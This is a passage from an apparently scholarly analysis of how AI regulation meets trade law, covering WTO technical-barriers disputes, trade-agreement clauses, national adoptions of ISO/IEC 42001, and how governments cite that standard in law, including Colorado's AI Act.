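Lachmann (2025), in *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?*, tested that idea on digital products. He reports that by late 2025, WTO members had submitted over 61,000 notifications under the TBT Agreement and raised 886 specific trade concerns, or about one for every 69 notifications. By then, 57 disputes had involved the agreement, 11 of which had led to findings under it. All 11 had also been the subject of a specific trade concern, in one case only after the dispute had begun.

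Nobody knows how many of the complaints raised in the Committee would otherwise have become lawsuits. Members have marked only 25 of the 886 concerns as fully or partly resolved, compared with 347 of 619 in the WTO's food safety committee. The gap probably has more to do with reporting habits than with results. In a third body, the Council for Trade in Goods, members reported 35% of 241 concerns as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026).

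Lachmann found 28 digital concerns in the WTO's own categories for cybersecurity, AI and the "Internet of Things" (everyday devices connected to the internet), and a keyword search added 19 more. He left out complaints that were only about testing arrangements, such as where a laboratory must be, or only about a device's physical parts. This gave 47 concerns by the summer of 2025, 25 of them from 2020 or later. The total depends on how digital concerns are defined, and da Fonseca Azevedo counted 51 a year earlier in a 2024 paper. Lachmann then read the public minutes to see whether governments responded to each other's arguments.

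| WTO member | Digital concerns it raised | Digital concerns about its own measures |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25 | 3 |
| China | 21 | 19 |
| EU | 18 | 16 |
| Japan | 17 | 0 |

Several members can raise the same concern, so the first column adds up to more than 47. All but one of the concerns involved China, the EU or the United States, and smaller developing countries hardly took part.

The governments often repeated themselves. Between 2017 and November 2025, members raised China's Cybersecurity Law 26 times and its Encryption Law 27 times. They raised another Chinese measure 37 times between 2011 and 2023. At the June 2018 meeting, both sides mostly referred back to their statements from the previous one. No member has marked any of the 47 concerns as resolved, and none of the concerns has turned into a dispute.

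This is not typical of the Committee. A WTO overview of trade policy counted 201 concerns that members discussed there in the year to October 2025, of which only 11 were persistent, meaning they had come up 16 times or more. Some digital complaints have also been useful. China abandoned a draft cybersecurity measure after complaints, and the United States thanked China for clarifying another rule on information technology. Governments also acknowledged constructive replies from Viet Nam about its cybersecurity laws.

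Lachmann's explanation is that a government may adjust a technical rule that few voters have heard of, but will defend a flagship law that took years to write. Complainants keep going anyway because repeating a complaint takes little effort, shows companies at home that their government is doing something, and avoids implying that it has accepted the measure. This seems right, although public minutes are limited evidence because they contain official statements and might not mention a deal that two governments reached privately.

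### China's complaint about the AI Act

In March 2022, four months after the EU notified its draft AI Act, China raised a specific trade concern with eight points about the draft. It raised the subject again later in 2022 and in 2023. *From Transparency to Standards* (Da Fonseca Azevedo, 2025) describes several of China's objections and the EU's answers. The last column below compares them with the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

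| China's objection | The EU's reply | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| The definition of an AI system is too broad | It has to cover future technology, and it draws on the OECD's definition | A new wording, close to the OECD's revised definition and still broad |
| Officials should have no right to see source code | They need a reasoned request and must need the code to check a high-risk system | Officials keep the right, but must first try tests and documents |
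| Concerns about the conformity assessment procedures | Providers follow the procedure that the relevant laws require | AI in regulated products still goes through those procedures |
| The penalties are out of proportion | They follow the model of the EU's data protection law | The top fine rose from 6% to 7% of worldwide turnover, and the fine for most other breaches fell from 4% to 3% |

The source code clause moved closer to what China wanted. The draft let officials see the code whenever they needed it to assess a high-risk system, while the final text requires them to exhaust other methods first or show that these are insufficient. But software companies had also lobbied against the clause, and the European Parliament and the member states rewrote much of the draft for their own reasons. The sequence of events does not show that a Chinese statement in Geneva caused the change.

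Lachmann doubts that it did. The adopted definition was hardly what China had requested, even though China stopped asking for a new one. In his reading, the EU used its replies to explain the draft rather than to gather ideas. He cites research finding that a concern raised about another prominent EU law contributed at most to changes on secondary and technical points. Da Fonseca Azevedo also calls the Committee's discussions of AI superficial, with little examination of the merits and no proposals for technical solutions.

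Neither scholar describes China asking the EU to use an ISO or IEC standard. The international text in their accounts is the OECD's definition of AI, which the EU, not China, cited. Timing explains much of this, since ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, the month EU legislators reached political agreement on the Act. China could have pointed to the draft standard during 2023, but it would have had to explain how a management standard with no rules on source code or fines addressed its complaints.

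The EU did not object that AI is a service and therefore outside the Committee's remit. Governments have disputed that remit before. South Korea once argued that a standard for mobile internet software belonged under the GATS. India claimed that its telecoms rules fell outside the TBT Agreement because they concerned national security, although the agreement lists national security as a legitimate objective. Lachmann finds that these objections have become rare. The Committee can therefore discuss rules for cloud-based AI even though no panel has decided that the agreement covers them.

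### Which AI rules have come before the Committee

The notified AI measures that da Fonseca Azevedo identifies by name come from the EU and Kenya. Kenya notified a code of practice for AI applications, a type of document that usually gives voluntary guidance. On the notification form, governments list the products a measure covers. The EU used a code for information technology from a classification of standards, while Kenya used the customs code for electrical machinery, which also covers televisions. Both governments fitted AI into a form designed for physical products, but their choices don't settle whether AI is a good.

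Many other notified rules affect AI indirectly, such as those on medical software or self-driving cars. In da Fonseca Azevedo's 2024 count of measures on digital products, the most active members included the United States, Brazil, the EU, China and Mexico.

Da Fonseca Azevedo does not mention a reference to an ISO or IEC standard in either of the two AI notices. The EU could not have cited ISO/IEC 42001 in 2021, because the standard was not published until 2023. Notices are also a poor way to identify governments that follow international standards, because a country that copied ISO/IEC 42001 into its law might never have to file one.

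Other countries have since passed AI laws. *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a note by the US Commerce Department's export promotion agency, the International Trade Administration, tells American companies that the Korean law took effect on 22 January 2026 and that they should check their compliance before entering the market.

China's recent complaints about EU law have moved on to other subjects. In *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act*, Feng reported in May 2026 that China had objected at the WTO to two more EU drafts. One would let the EU designate countries as cybersecurity risks. According to the Third World Network, a research and campaigning group, China complained in the services council that the EU was introducing "non-technical risks" to target 18 sectors. An international standard does little to settle a dispute over whether a Chinese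 supplier can be trusted.

### AI on the Committee's agenda

The Committee also holds sessions where governments discuss a subject without raising complaints against each other. In 2023, some of these sessions were about cooperation on digital regulation, including AI. Standards bodies also attend, and ISO and IEC have briefed members on their AI work.

In November 2025 the Committee held a session on international standards for AI, semiconductors and satellite positioning. The WTO's note on the meeting, *Los Miembros examinan normas sobre tecnología, abordan 70 preocupaciones comerciales*, reports that several members refer to international standards for such technologies when they write regulations, but it does not name the members or the standards. Speakers also wanted standards to keep up with the technology and more developing countries to help write them. Members raised 12 new trade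 concerns at the same meeting, and the note lists subjects including cybersecurity and cosmetics, but not AI. Business and Maritime West Africa, a trade news site, counted eight such sessions in its summary of 2025.

AI was less prominent at the Committee's 100th meeting, on 10–13 November 2026. The WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026) describes sessions on developing standards, data standards that work across systems, and 3D printing. Members discussed 79 trade concerns and adopted guidelines on voluntarily sharing information through notifications. Britain, Australia and Canada reported progress on an Indonesian law about halal products, a kind of practical result the Committee has not yet produced on AI.

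Another WTO committee, which oversees an agreement to remove tariffs on information technology, held a workshop on AI in June 2026 at the suggestion of China and Thailand. Jiao (焦) (2026), in *世贸组织研讨会聚焦信息技术协定支持人工智能发展*, a report by China's state news agency, says that Thailand's ambassador called for more cooperation on international standards and that China's ambassador wanted members to consider adding new AI products to the tariff-free list. Such meetings can spread knowledge of ISO's work among trade officials, who may pass it on to their regulators. They create no obligation, and the discussions that the WTO has summarised covered standards for AI in general and included no proposal to limit what an AI system may do.

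### Standards clauses in CPTPP and USMCA

Trade agreements between smaller groups of countries can go further than the WTO. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), signed in 2018, links Japan, Canada, Australia, Britain and others. It has no article on AI, but its chapter on technical barriers incorporates several WTO rules, including the duty to use international standards and the trade-law presumption. It also requires members to apply the TBT Committee's six principles when deciding whether a standard is international.

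A CPTPP member cannot use the agreement's own dispute procedure for a complaint based only on the WTO rules that the agreement copies. If Country A and the manufacturer's country both belonged to CPTPP, the manufacturer's government would still have to go to the WTO to complain that Country A had ignored international standards.

The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since 2020, also uses the six principles and forbids its members to add their own criteria. A member may not refuse to recognise a standard as international because of where the standards body is based or because the body does not work through national delegations. Neither objection would affect ISO or IEC, but without this rule a government could raise both against the engineers' association IEEE, which is based in the United States and has individual and company members. The rule therefore makes it easier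 for American organisations to claim the same status as ISO and IEC. If several bodies publish competing AI standards, a government that wants to regulate can choose among them, and ISO/IEC 42001 loses some of its advantage.

Both agreements limit regulators' power to demand source code, which they might use to oversee AI. CPTPP forbids members to demand the source code of mass-market software as a condition of sale, with an exception for critical infrastructure. USMCA extends the ban to algorithms expressed in the code, but lets regulators and courts demand access for a specific investigation or inspection. China wanted much the same protection from the EU. The United States later withdrew its support for source code rules in separate e-commerce talks among a group of WTO members, and the text the group settled on in 2024 omits them.

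These clauses would not prevent Country A from enforcing its 5% limit, since it can test a triage model on patient records without seeing the code. They could make it harder for a regulator to inspect how a model works before approving it. On this subject, trade agreements limit what a safety rule can require but do not set safety rules themselves.

### Agreements with an article on AI

According to da Fonseca Azevedo (2024), who used a database of digital trade provisions, only five trade agreements dealt specifically with AI as of October 2024. Singapore had signed four of them: one each with Australia, Britain and South Korea, and the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement (DEPA) with Chile and New Zealand. The fifth was the free trade agreement between Britain and New Zealand. Most of the AI clauses are promises to cooperate on frameworks for trustworthy, safe and ethical AI. The agreement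 between Britain and Singapore is the broadest, covering technical standards, the transparency of algorithms and joint testing. None of the five addresses AI's effects on human rights, including privacy.

DEPA, signed in 2020, shows how weak the wording is. Its members "shall endeavour" to promote ethical and governance frameworks for AI. In doing so, they must try to take into account internationally recognised principles such as transparency, fairness and explainability (people being able to understand why a system produced a result). A government could fairly claim to have done this by encouraging companies to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 or by publishing a short list of principles on its website, and it would be in clear breach only if it did almost nothing.

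The parties signed all five agreements before ISO/IEC 42001 was published, so none of the agreements could have named it. Sekine (2024) found that the EU did not promote AI governance in its free trade agreements or its digital agreements, although it was then finishing an ambitious AI law. Li and Tanita (2024), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, compare AI clauses in trade agreements with national AI policies and recommend new rules specifically for AI. Such rules could refer to international standards, but governments would first have to agree on something firmer than an intention to cooperate.

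### What the United States wants

American officials support international AI standards as long as American industry plays a large part in writing them. At the November 2025 meeting of the TBT Committee, the United States presented a new programme on standards for information technology and other critical technologies. ANSI manages the programme and also runs SC 42's secretariat. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told its AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

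The two aims are compatible because a voluntary standard lets companies show buyers that they are responsible, while a foreign law can keep a product off the market. America's AI Action Plan, published by the White House in July 2025, criticised international bodies for proposing burdensome rules and called for American influence in standard-setting to promote innovation and counter China. Da Fonseca Azevedo quotes the scholar Sebastian Klotz on older American accusations that European countries hijack ISO's procedures to turn European standards into global ones.

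Recent American trade deals rely on tariffs for enforcement. In a framework announced in November 2025, Argentina agreed to admit American goods that meet American or international standards without further conformity assessment. If a country made the same promise and then adopted Country A's 5% limit, it might have to admit an American triage terminal that met American rules but had never taken the official test. South Korea promised in the same month that its laws on digital services, including those on online platforms, would not discriminate against American companies. The EU and the United States agreed in August 2025 to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", though the European Commission insisted that its digital laws were not negotiable. None of these three texts names an ISO or IEC standard on AI.

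The Argentine wording treats American and international standards as alternatives, so an exporter can choose the American one and ignore ISO. The deal removes a second round of checks, as the TBT Agreement's negotiators wanted, but by accepting the stronger partner's rules. It gives Argentina no new reason to adopt ISO/IEC 42001.

### Has pressure changed an AI rule?

There is no well-documented case of a country changing an AI rule because of a complaint in the TBT Committee or a standards clause in a trade agreement. The closest candidate is the narrowing of the right to see source code in the AI Act, but European politics explains that change at least as well as Chinese diplomacy does.

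Pressure backed by tariffs is more effective. In June 2025 Canada dropped its digital services tax, which applied to the revenue of large technology companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. This is a clear case of trade pressure, with a public threat, a quick reversal and an official statement linking the two, although the tax was unrelated to AI or standards.

It is harder to tell whether American pressure led the EU to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, after months of American criticism of EU digital laws. European companies had also asked for more time, and the Commission's main stated reason was that the standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. American pressure may have made the decision easier, but the missing standards would probably have made a delay necessary anyway.

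## How national standards bodies adopt ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 has spread quickly without trade pressure, which has had few clear effects on AI rules. By September 2026, standards bodies in more than 40 countries had published it as a national standard or were bound to do so. A national body adopts the standard by issuing the international text under its own number. The process is mostly administrative, involving committees, ballots and new cover pages.

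### From the ballot to the shop

A country takes part in ISO's work through a mirror committee, a national group that follows an international committee and decides how the country votes. In Canada, a technical committee run by CSA Group, a standards publisher, does this for all of JTC 1's work on information technology. Members usually come from companies, universities, government agencies and sometimes consumer groups. The panel that later approved Japan's edition of the AI standard included people from Hitachi, NEC, two universities, a ministry and an association of consumer advisers.

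National bodies voted on the final draft from 6 October to 1 December 2023. At that stage a country can accept or reject the text but cannot rewrite it. For approval, ISO and IEC require a two-thirds majority of the voting members that participate in the subcommittee, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against. The cover of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) carried a notice that drafts may become "standards to which reference may be made in national regulations". The notice is routine on ISO drafts, but it means that voters had been told a legislature might later use the text.

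ISO published the standard on 18 December 2023. The ballot had settled only that an international text would exist. Each national body then decides whether to adopt it, and its vote in the ballot doesn't commit it either way. Companies can buy the ISO edition without waiting for a national one. ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023) announced that the text was on sale in its American web shop on 27 December, seven months before an American edition existed.

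The people who shaped their country's vote on the standard often also decide whether to adopt it. According to CSA Group's *CSA ISO/IEC 42001-2025* (2025), the Canadian mirror committee reviewed the published standard, found it acceptable for use in Canada and approved it without modification. In India, a committee on AI recommended adoption and a council for electronics and information technology approved it. China also has a large stake in the text. SESEC (2026), a European project that reports on Chinese standardisation, counts more than 100 Chinese experts in SC 42, including the leaders of its working groups on data and on computational approaches to AI. Committees that have spent years debating the wording have little reason to change it when they adopt the standard.

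Many bodies also consult the public. Enterprise Singapore (2024), the government agency that runs Singapore's standards programme, invited comments on the draft national edition for 62 days, from 2 August to 3 October 2024. The WTO's code for standards bodies normally requires at least 60. The agency told the public that it sets its standards in accordance with WTO requirements. Trade law influenced the procedure here, but it did not determine whether Singapore should have an AI management standard.

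### Identical and modified texts

ISO/IEC Guide 21 explains how to turn an international standard into a national one and classifies the national versions by how closely they match the original.

| Degree | What the national body may do | Can a company that meets one text assume it meets the other? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | Translate, correct misprints, change the title, add notes for information | Yes |
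| Modified | Change the technical content, if it marks and explains the changes | No |
| Not equivalent | Change the content without clearly identifying the changes | No, and the guide does not count this as adoption |

Standards bodies do adopt some international standards with modifications. The notice in which Singapore proposed to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged also listed its national standards for plastic-insulated electrical cables. Singapore had adopted the IEC text on flexible cords unchanged but modified the one on cables for fixed wiring.

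A country could treat ISO/IEC 42001 the same way. If it wanted triage models to miss no more than 5% of urgent patients, its standards body could add that limit, flag it as a national deviation and publish the result as a modified text. A hospital that set its own limit at 25% would meet the ISO standard but not the national one, and exporters would lose the single set of requirements they wanted.

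National editions classed as identical still differ in small ways. In the foreword to the Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards tells readers to read "Indian Standard" for "International Standard" and to treat commas in numbers as decimal points. It also replaces the vocabulary standard that ISO/IEC 42001 relies on with its Indian edition. China shortened the title. The Japanese Standards Association's *JIS Q 42001* (2025) is a full translation that uses a dotted line to mark explanatory notes not found in ISO's text.

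National standards bodies also number their editions differently. India adds its own prefix to ISO's number, an approach the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Know your standards* catalogue lists as "Identical under single numbering". China gave its edition a different number, GB/T 45081-2024, so a foreign buyer who sees that number on a certificate may not realise it is the same standard.

### One approval for 34 countries

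In most of the world each country decides for itself whether to adopt an international standard, but in Europe a single approval covers a whole group of countries. CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC are private associations of national standards bodies, and their rules require members to publish every European standard. Agreements with ISO and IEC let them share drafting and vote in parallel, so one text can become an international and a European standard at about the same time. For ISO/IEC 42001, CEN and CENELEC instead adopted the finished text more than two years after its international publication.

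CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 on 13 March 2026, "without any modification". Members had until September 2026 to give it the status of a national standard, by publishing the text or a notice endorsing it, and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. CEN's weighted voting gives larger countries more influence, and a body that votes against a European standard normally has to publish it anyway. SIST, the Slovenian body, started its national procedure on 31 March and published its edition on 7 May.

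The rule covers the standards bodies of 34 countries: the 27 EU members, Britain, Iceland, North Macedonia, Norway, Serbia, Switzerland and Türkiye. Serbia was not a WTO member when CEN approved the text, so no WTO rule on standards applied to it. Only CEN's rules obliged Serbia's standards body to publish the AI standard. Those rules are much stricter than the WTO code, which never requires a body to publish a particular standard.

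The European decision added fewer than 34 new texts. Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Italy had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 separately, according to an Irish standards shop's list of national versions. Slovenia's SIST issued it as SIST ISO/IEC 42001:2025 in October 2025, then published it again within seven months with the European label in place of the ISO one. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) says the new edition has no technical differences from the 2023 British edition and offers a refund to anyone who bought it by mistake.

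But the decision does prevent CEN members from publishing a modified ISO/IEC 42001 as their national standard. If a Danish committee wanted a cap on missed urgent patients, it would have to put it in a separate document, such as a Danish standard on testing triage software. That would probably not conflict with the European text, which leaves such figures to the organisation.

### Where the standard is now a national one

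The table gives the date of publication where the national body or its catalogue states one.

| Country | National standard | Date | Changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark and Norway | DS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023, NS-ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 2023 edition | None |
| Britain | BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 2023 edition | None |
| Australia | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 16 February 2024 | None |
| Sweden and Italy | SS-ISO/IEC 42001:2024, UNI CEI ISO/IEC 42001:2024 | 2024 | None |
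| Brazil | ABNT NBR ISO/IEC 42001:2024 | By June 2024 | Translation |
| India | IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | July 2024 | None beyond the foreword |
| United States | INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024) | 29 July 2024 | None |
| China | GB/T 45081-2024 | 28 November 2024 | Translation, shorter title |
| Singapore | SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024 | 2024 edition | None in the draft |
| Canada | CSA ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | 1 March 2025 | None |
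| Japan | JIS Q 42001:2025 | 20 August 2025 | Translation, marked notes |
| Colombia | National adoption of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | September 2025 | None reported |
| 34 CEN members | EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 under national prefixes | Deadline September 2026 | None |

Several of these dates come from shop catalogues, including the date for ANSI's *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023(2024)* (2024). ANSI's own web shop labels *INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024)* (2024) an "Identical National Adoption". The date for Canada comes from the shop of DIN, the German standards body. Singapore's edition appears in a list kept by IMDA, the country's regulator for information technology and media. CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) already had British, Dutch, Irish, Swedish and Spanish editions.

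South Korea's trade and industry ministry also planned to adopt the ISO text as a Korean standard in the first half of 2025, after two months of comments and a committee review, according to *Announcement of Korea's National Standard for AI Management Systems* by the certification consultancy GCA Korea.

None of the bodies in the table is known to have changed a technical requirement. Other bodies may have considered the standard and decided against adopting it, but refusals are hard to find because a body that rejects a standard usually has nothing to publish. The table therefore makes adoption look more widespread than it is.

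### Why the bodies adopted it

The WTO's code for standards bodies can explain part of the pattern, because bodies taking the easiest way to comply with it would be expected to adopt identical texts, as the table shows. But it doesn't explain the differences in timing. The same terms applied to WTO members throughout, yet Australia took 60 days to adopt the standard, the United States seven months and Japan 20 months. The code also doesn't require a body to have an AI management standard, so it explains the choice of text better than the decision to publish.

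The code leaves national bodies room to keep their own standards. Brazil's standards body, ABNT, has accepted the code, yet only about 30% of its catalogue consists of international standards, according to its president, Esper (2024). This doesn't mean ABNT breaks the rules, since many national standards deal with local materials or practices that have no international counterpart. In AI, however, *Normas regulamentadoras da inteligência artificial no Brasil* (Oliveira, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) found that all five documents ABNT had published by June 2024 came from ISO and IEC. Brazil had no established national AI standards for them to replace.

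ISO membership gives a national standards body the right to vote on a standard and to adopt and sell it in its own country, but does not require the body to adopt it.

The most general explanation for adoption is probably that it takes little work. According to Standards Australia (2024), experts from over 50 countries took part in writing the standard. A national body only has to review it in committee, add a foreword and perhaps translate it. A small country may lack the specialists to write its own standard, and few foreign buyers would recognise a certificate based on it.

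Revenue from selling the standard is a weaker reason to adopt it. The Irish shop charges €285.94 before tax for the American edition, and DIN charges €260 for the Canadian one, although both contain the same requirements as ISO's 51 pages. But a national body can sell the ISO edition without adopting it, as ANSI did. Adoption may do more to help sell related services. Standards Australia promoted a training course when it announced its adoption, and BSI earns fees from certification. In China, the organisations that drafted *GB/T 45081-2024* (2024) included Huawei, Alibaba Cloud and Ant Group, but also a testing institute and a certification company, which stand to gain if more Chinese firms want audits.

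The public reasons given for adopting the standard include exporters' interests. Baker McKenzie (2025), a law firm, told clients that certification would help Colombian companies stand out in international markets and comply with emerging rules, and linked Colombia's adoption of the standard to its national AI strategy. GCA Korea lists easier entry into foreign markets among the benefits. Both firms advise companies on such matters, so they benefit from presenting the standard as valuable. Standards Australia cited business confidence and a route to regulatory compliance, and predicted that the standard would become the key one for AI governance in Australia and abroad. A standards body that believes this prediction has a good reason to adopt early, and each adoption makes the prediction a little more likely to come true.

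Imitation between standards bodies is hard to separate from other causes of adoption, because a body that copies its neighbours publishes the same text as one that picks the standard from ISO's catalogue. The European editions are an exception, since CEN's rules fully explain them once a majority has approved the text. For the other countries, habit, low cost and commercial hopes fit the evidence better than fear of a WTO complaint. The announcements from Australia, Canada and India do not cite WTO law as a reason for adopting the standard.

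### How ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 spread

Research on older management standards helps separate the effects of trade from those of trade law, although it counts the certificates that companies obtained. National editions play only a small part in certification, since a company can earn an ISO 9001 certificate in a country whose standards body never published a national edition.

In 2002 Isin Guler, Mauro Guillén and John Muir Macpherson published a study of certification to ISO 9000, the family of standards that includes ISO 9001, in 85 countries between 1993 and 1998. They used statistical models to find what predicted the growth of certificates in each country. Governments and foreign multinationals both increased the number of certificates, and so did trade ties. Companies responded to certification in the countries they traded with most and in countries with a similar position in world trade,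 which were often their competitors.

In 2006, Charles Corbett used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test a more specific account of how ISO 9000 spread. In this account, European companies were the first to seek certificates in large numbers. They then asked their suppliers for them, including suppliers abroad, and from there the practice spread to firms that did not export to Europe. The survey answers were consistent with this. Corbett concluded that a firm that exports goods to a country may import management practices from it.

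Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski found a similar pattern for ISO 14001, the environmental standard, in a 2006 study of 108 countries over seven years. Trade encouraged companies to seek certificates only if their country's main export markets had already taken up the standard.

Trade law cannot easily explain these differences, because most of the countries belonged to the WTO and had the same duties under the TBT Agreement, whether they exported to Germany or to a neighbour with no interest in certificates. The agreement may have given all of them a small push, which this sort of comparison would miss. It may also have helped indirectly, by making it easier for governments to trust one international text. But the variation that researchers could measure followed who the countries' customers were, and customers can require a certificate without a treaty.

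AI may not follow the same path. Buyers of car parts asked for ISO 9001 because they relied on factories they rarely saw, and buyers of AI have similar reasons to want assurance about their suppliers. But AI buyers can often try a model on their own data before paying for it, an option car makers had to a lesser degree. The hospital in the earlier example can test a triage model on last year's patients. If buyers find such tests more informative than certificates, demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certification could stay lower than one would expect from the number of national editions.

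The older standards also suggest that suppliers to large foreign companies would feel the pressure first. If a European or American company required ISO/IEC 42001 from its software suppliers, a developer in Colombia or India would have a reason to get certified. The national edition might make this easier by offering a familiar number or a text in the local language.

### No new duty for companies

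None of these adoptions requires companies to follow the standard. The T in the name of China's standard stands for "recommended", and the catalogue lists it as such. Japan's minister of economy, trade and industry formally established JIS Q 42001 and published a notice in the official gazette, but Japanese companies may ignore the standard. The title of the Brazilian study of ABNT's five AI documents calls them regulatory standards, which can mislead because companies follow them voluntarily.

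Adoption makes the text easier to use. A Japanese official drafting a regulation or a purchasing contract can now cite a Japanese document with a Japanese number, and lawyers and companies can read it without relying on English. The same is true in China and Brazil, though in each country an official still has to decide to cite it.

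## How a voluntary AI standard becomes a legal requirement

How far a national edition of ISO/IEC 42001 binds companies depends on how officials cite it. For example, if a manufacturer sells triage software in a country that has adopted the standard but ignores it, the legal consequences depend on how officials there have cited it.

| What the government does | What the manufacturer loses |
|---|---|
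| Recommends the standard in official guidance | Nothing directly |
| Asks for it when public hospitals buy software | Those sales |
| Offers a legal defence to companies that follow it | The defence, if a regulator sues |
| Names it in a law as something to consider or use | Its compliance with the law, depending on the wording |
| Makes a certificate compulsory | The right to sell its software |

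A government can stop at any of these stages, skip some of them or go back.

### Recommendations

Australia came close to making voluntary AI guidance compulsory. In September 2024, its government published a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails", such as running a risk process and testing models before use, and aligned them with ISO/IEC 42001 and the American NIST framework. It also proposed making similar guardrails compulsory in high-risk settings, but its National AI Plan dropped that proposal in December 2025 and relied on existing laws. The government presented alignment with international practice as a convenience for business, which is a commercial reason rather than a WTO duty.

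Other governments have also kept to guidance. Singapore's regulator IMDA helped publish a table matching ISO/IEC 42001 with AI Verify, the country's voluntary testing framework, so that companies that have followed one can see what remains to be done for the other. AI Verify includes technical tests of models but sets no pass marks. Japan's AI law of May 2025 requires the government to write guidelines in keeping with international norms, but sets no fines for companies that ignore them.

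India's electronics and IT ministry, MeitY, chose a similar approach in its *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which give a new AI Safety Institute the job of drafting standards and testing systems for safety. The guidelines combine voluntary measures with technical and legal tools, according to a law firm's summary, AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025). At the launch, the government's chief scientific adviser named "Do No Harm" as the guiding principle and spoke of flexibility and room for innovation, according to News On AIR's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025). The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Compendium on Standardization for Artificial Intelligence* does not attach a legal duty to India's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 or cite trade rules as a reason for adopting it.

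Guidance can still matter in court. In countries with English-style law, a patient harmed by triage software can sue the manufacturer for negligence, and the court asks whether the manufacturer took reasonable care. The patient's lawyer could point out that the government recommended ISO/IEC 42001 and the manufacturer ignored it. A manufacturer that followed the standard could cite it too, but would not automatically win. In 1932 an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for coal barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, even though few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

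### Public purchasing

In *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025), Faveri, Shank and colleagues contrast a government's "power of the pen" (its laws) with its "power of the purse", which includes the conditions it sets when it buys things. Purchasing conditions are quicker to introduce because a ministry can usually change its tender documents without the legislature's approval.

In November 2024 the British government consulted on AI Management Essentials, a questionnaire that lets companies assess their own practices. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and the EU's AI Act. The government hoped to build it into public purchasing later. Companies can complete it without an auditor, so a tender that required it would demand less than one that required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

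South Korea's AI Basic Act links certification to government purchasing more directly. Companies that supply "high-impact" AI, a category that includes many uses in health care, must try to get their systems checked or certified in advance. Government agencies must give priority to products that have passed such checks. The Act leaves the choice of standards to the science ministry, which must cooperate with international standards bodies. The Act's stated aims are to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their lives and make the country more competitive.

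Trade law has little influence on public purchases because the TBT Agreement exempts them. However, countries that have joined the WTO's procurement agreement, including Britain, South Korea and the United States, should, where appropriate, base their technical specifications on international standards and, as under the TBT Agreement, describe performance instead of design. If a hospital cited this rule to justify requiring ISO/IEC 42001 certification, a supplier could object that a limit on how many patients the software misses describes performance better. The agreement also allows only those conditions on suppliers that are essential to show they can do the job, and a small software company might argue that certification isn't essential.

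### Colorado's defence

The best-known attempt to give companies a legal benefit for following ISO/IEC 42001 was Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024). It covered AI that plays a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans and housing. Companies that built or used such systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from unlawful discrimination.

The law required a company that used such AI to run a risk management programme. Whether the programme was reasonable depended partly on how it compared with the NIST framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or a recognised framework at least as strict as the law, and partly on the company's size, the type of system and the sensitivity of the data.

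The standard was also part of a defence. Suppose a bank's model unlawfully rejected older applicants for loans, and the state's attorney general, the only official who could enforce the law, took the bank to court. The bank had a defence if it met two conditions:

1. It had discovered and corrected the problem itself, through feedback it had invited from users, through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) or through an internal review.
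2. It otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with another framework that the law accepted.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not have helped the bank if the attorney general's staff had found the problem first. The law required only compliance, not a certificate, although a certificate would have been useful evidence. This design was sensible because it rewarded companies for looking for their own mistakes without excusing discrimination they had failed to correct. The legislature banned discrimination, and the standard only affected what happened to a company that had broken the law.

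Colorado's legislature postponed the start of its AI Act from February to June 2026, then replaced the law before the new date. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mentions neither ISO nor NIST. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains that lawmakers adopted a working group's proposal almost word for word. They removed the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the risk management programme, which left little role for a management standard.

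The law replaces the defence with time for companies to fix violations, which Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, lists among the main changes. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, the company gets 60 days to do so before any enforcement. Companies that break the law knowingly or repeatedly have no right to this period, and the provision ends in 2030.

The new duties are narrower but more concrete. A company must tell people when AI will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the AI's role within 30 days, let them correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with authority to change the outcome. A company could comply fully with ISO/IEC 42001 without doing any of these things.

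Neither bill cites trade rules as a reason for its approach, and the TBT Agreement would hardly apply to decisions about loans and jobs.

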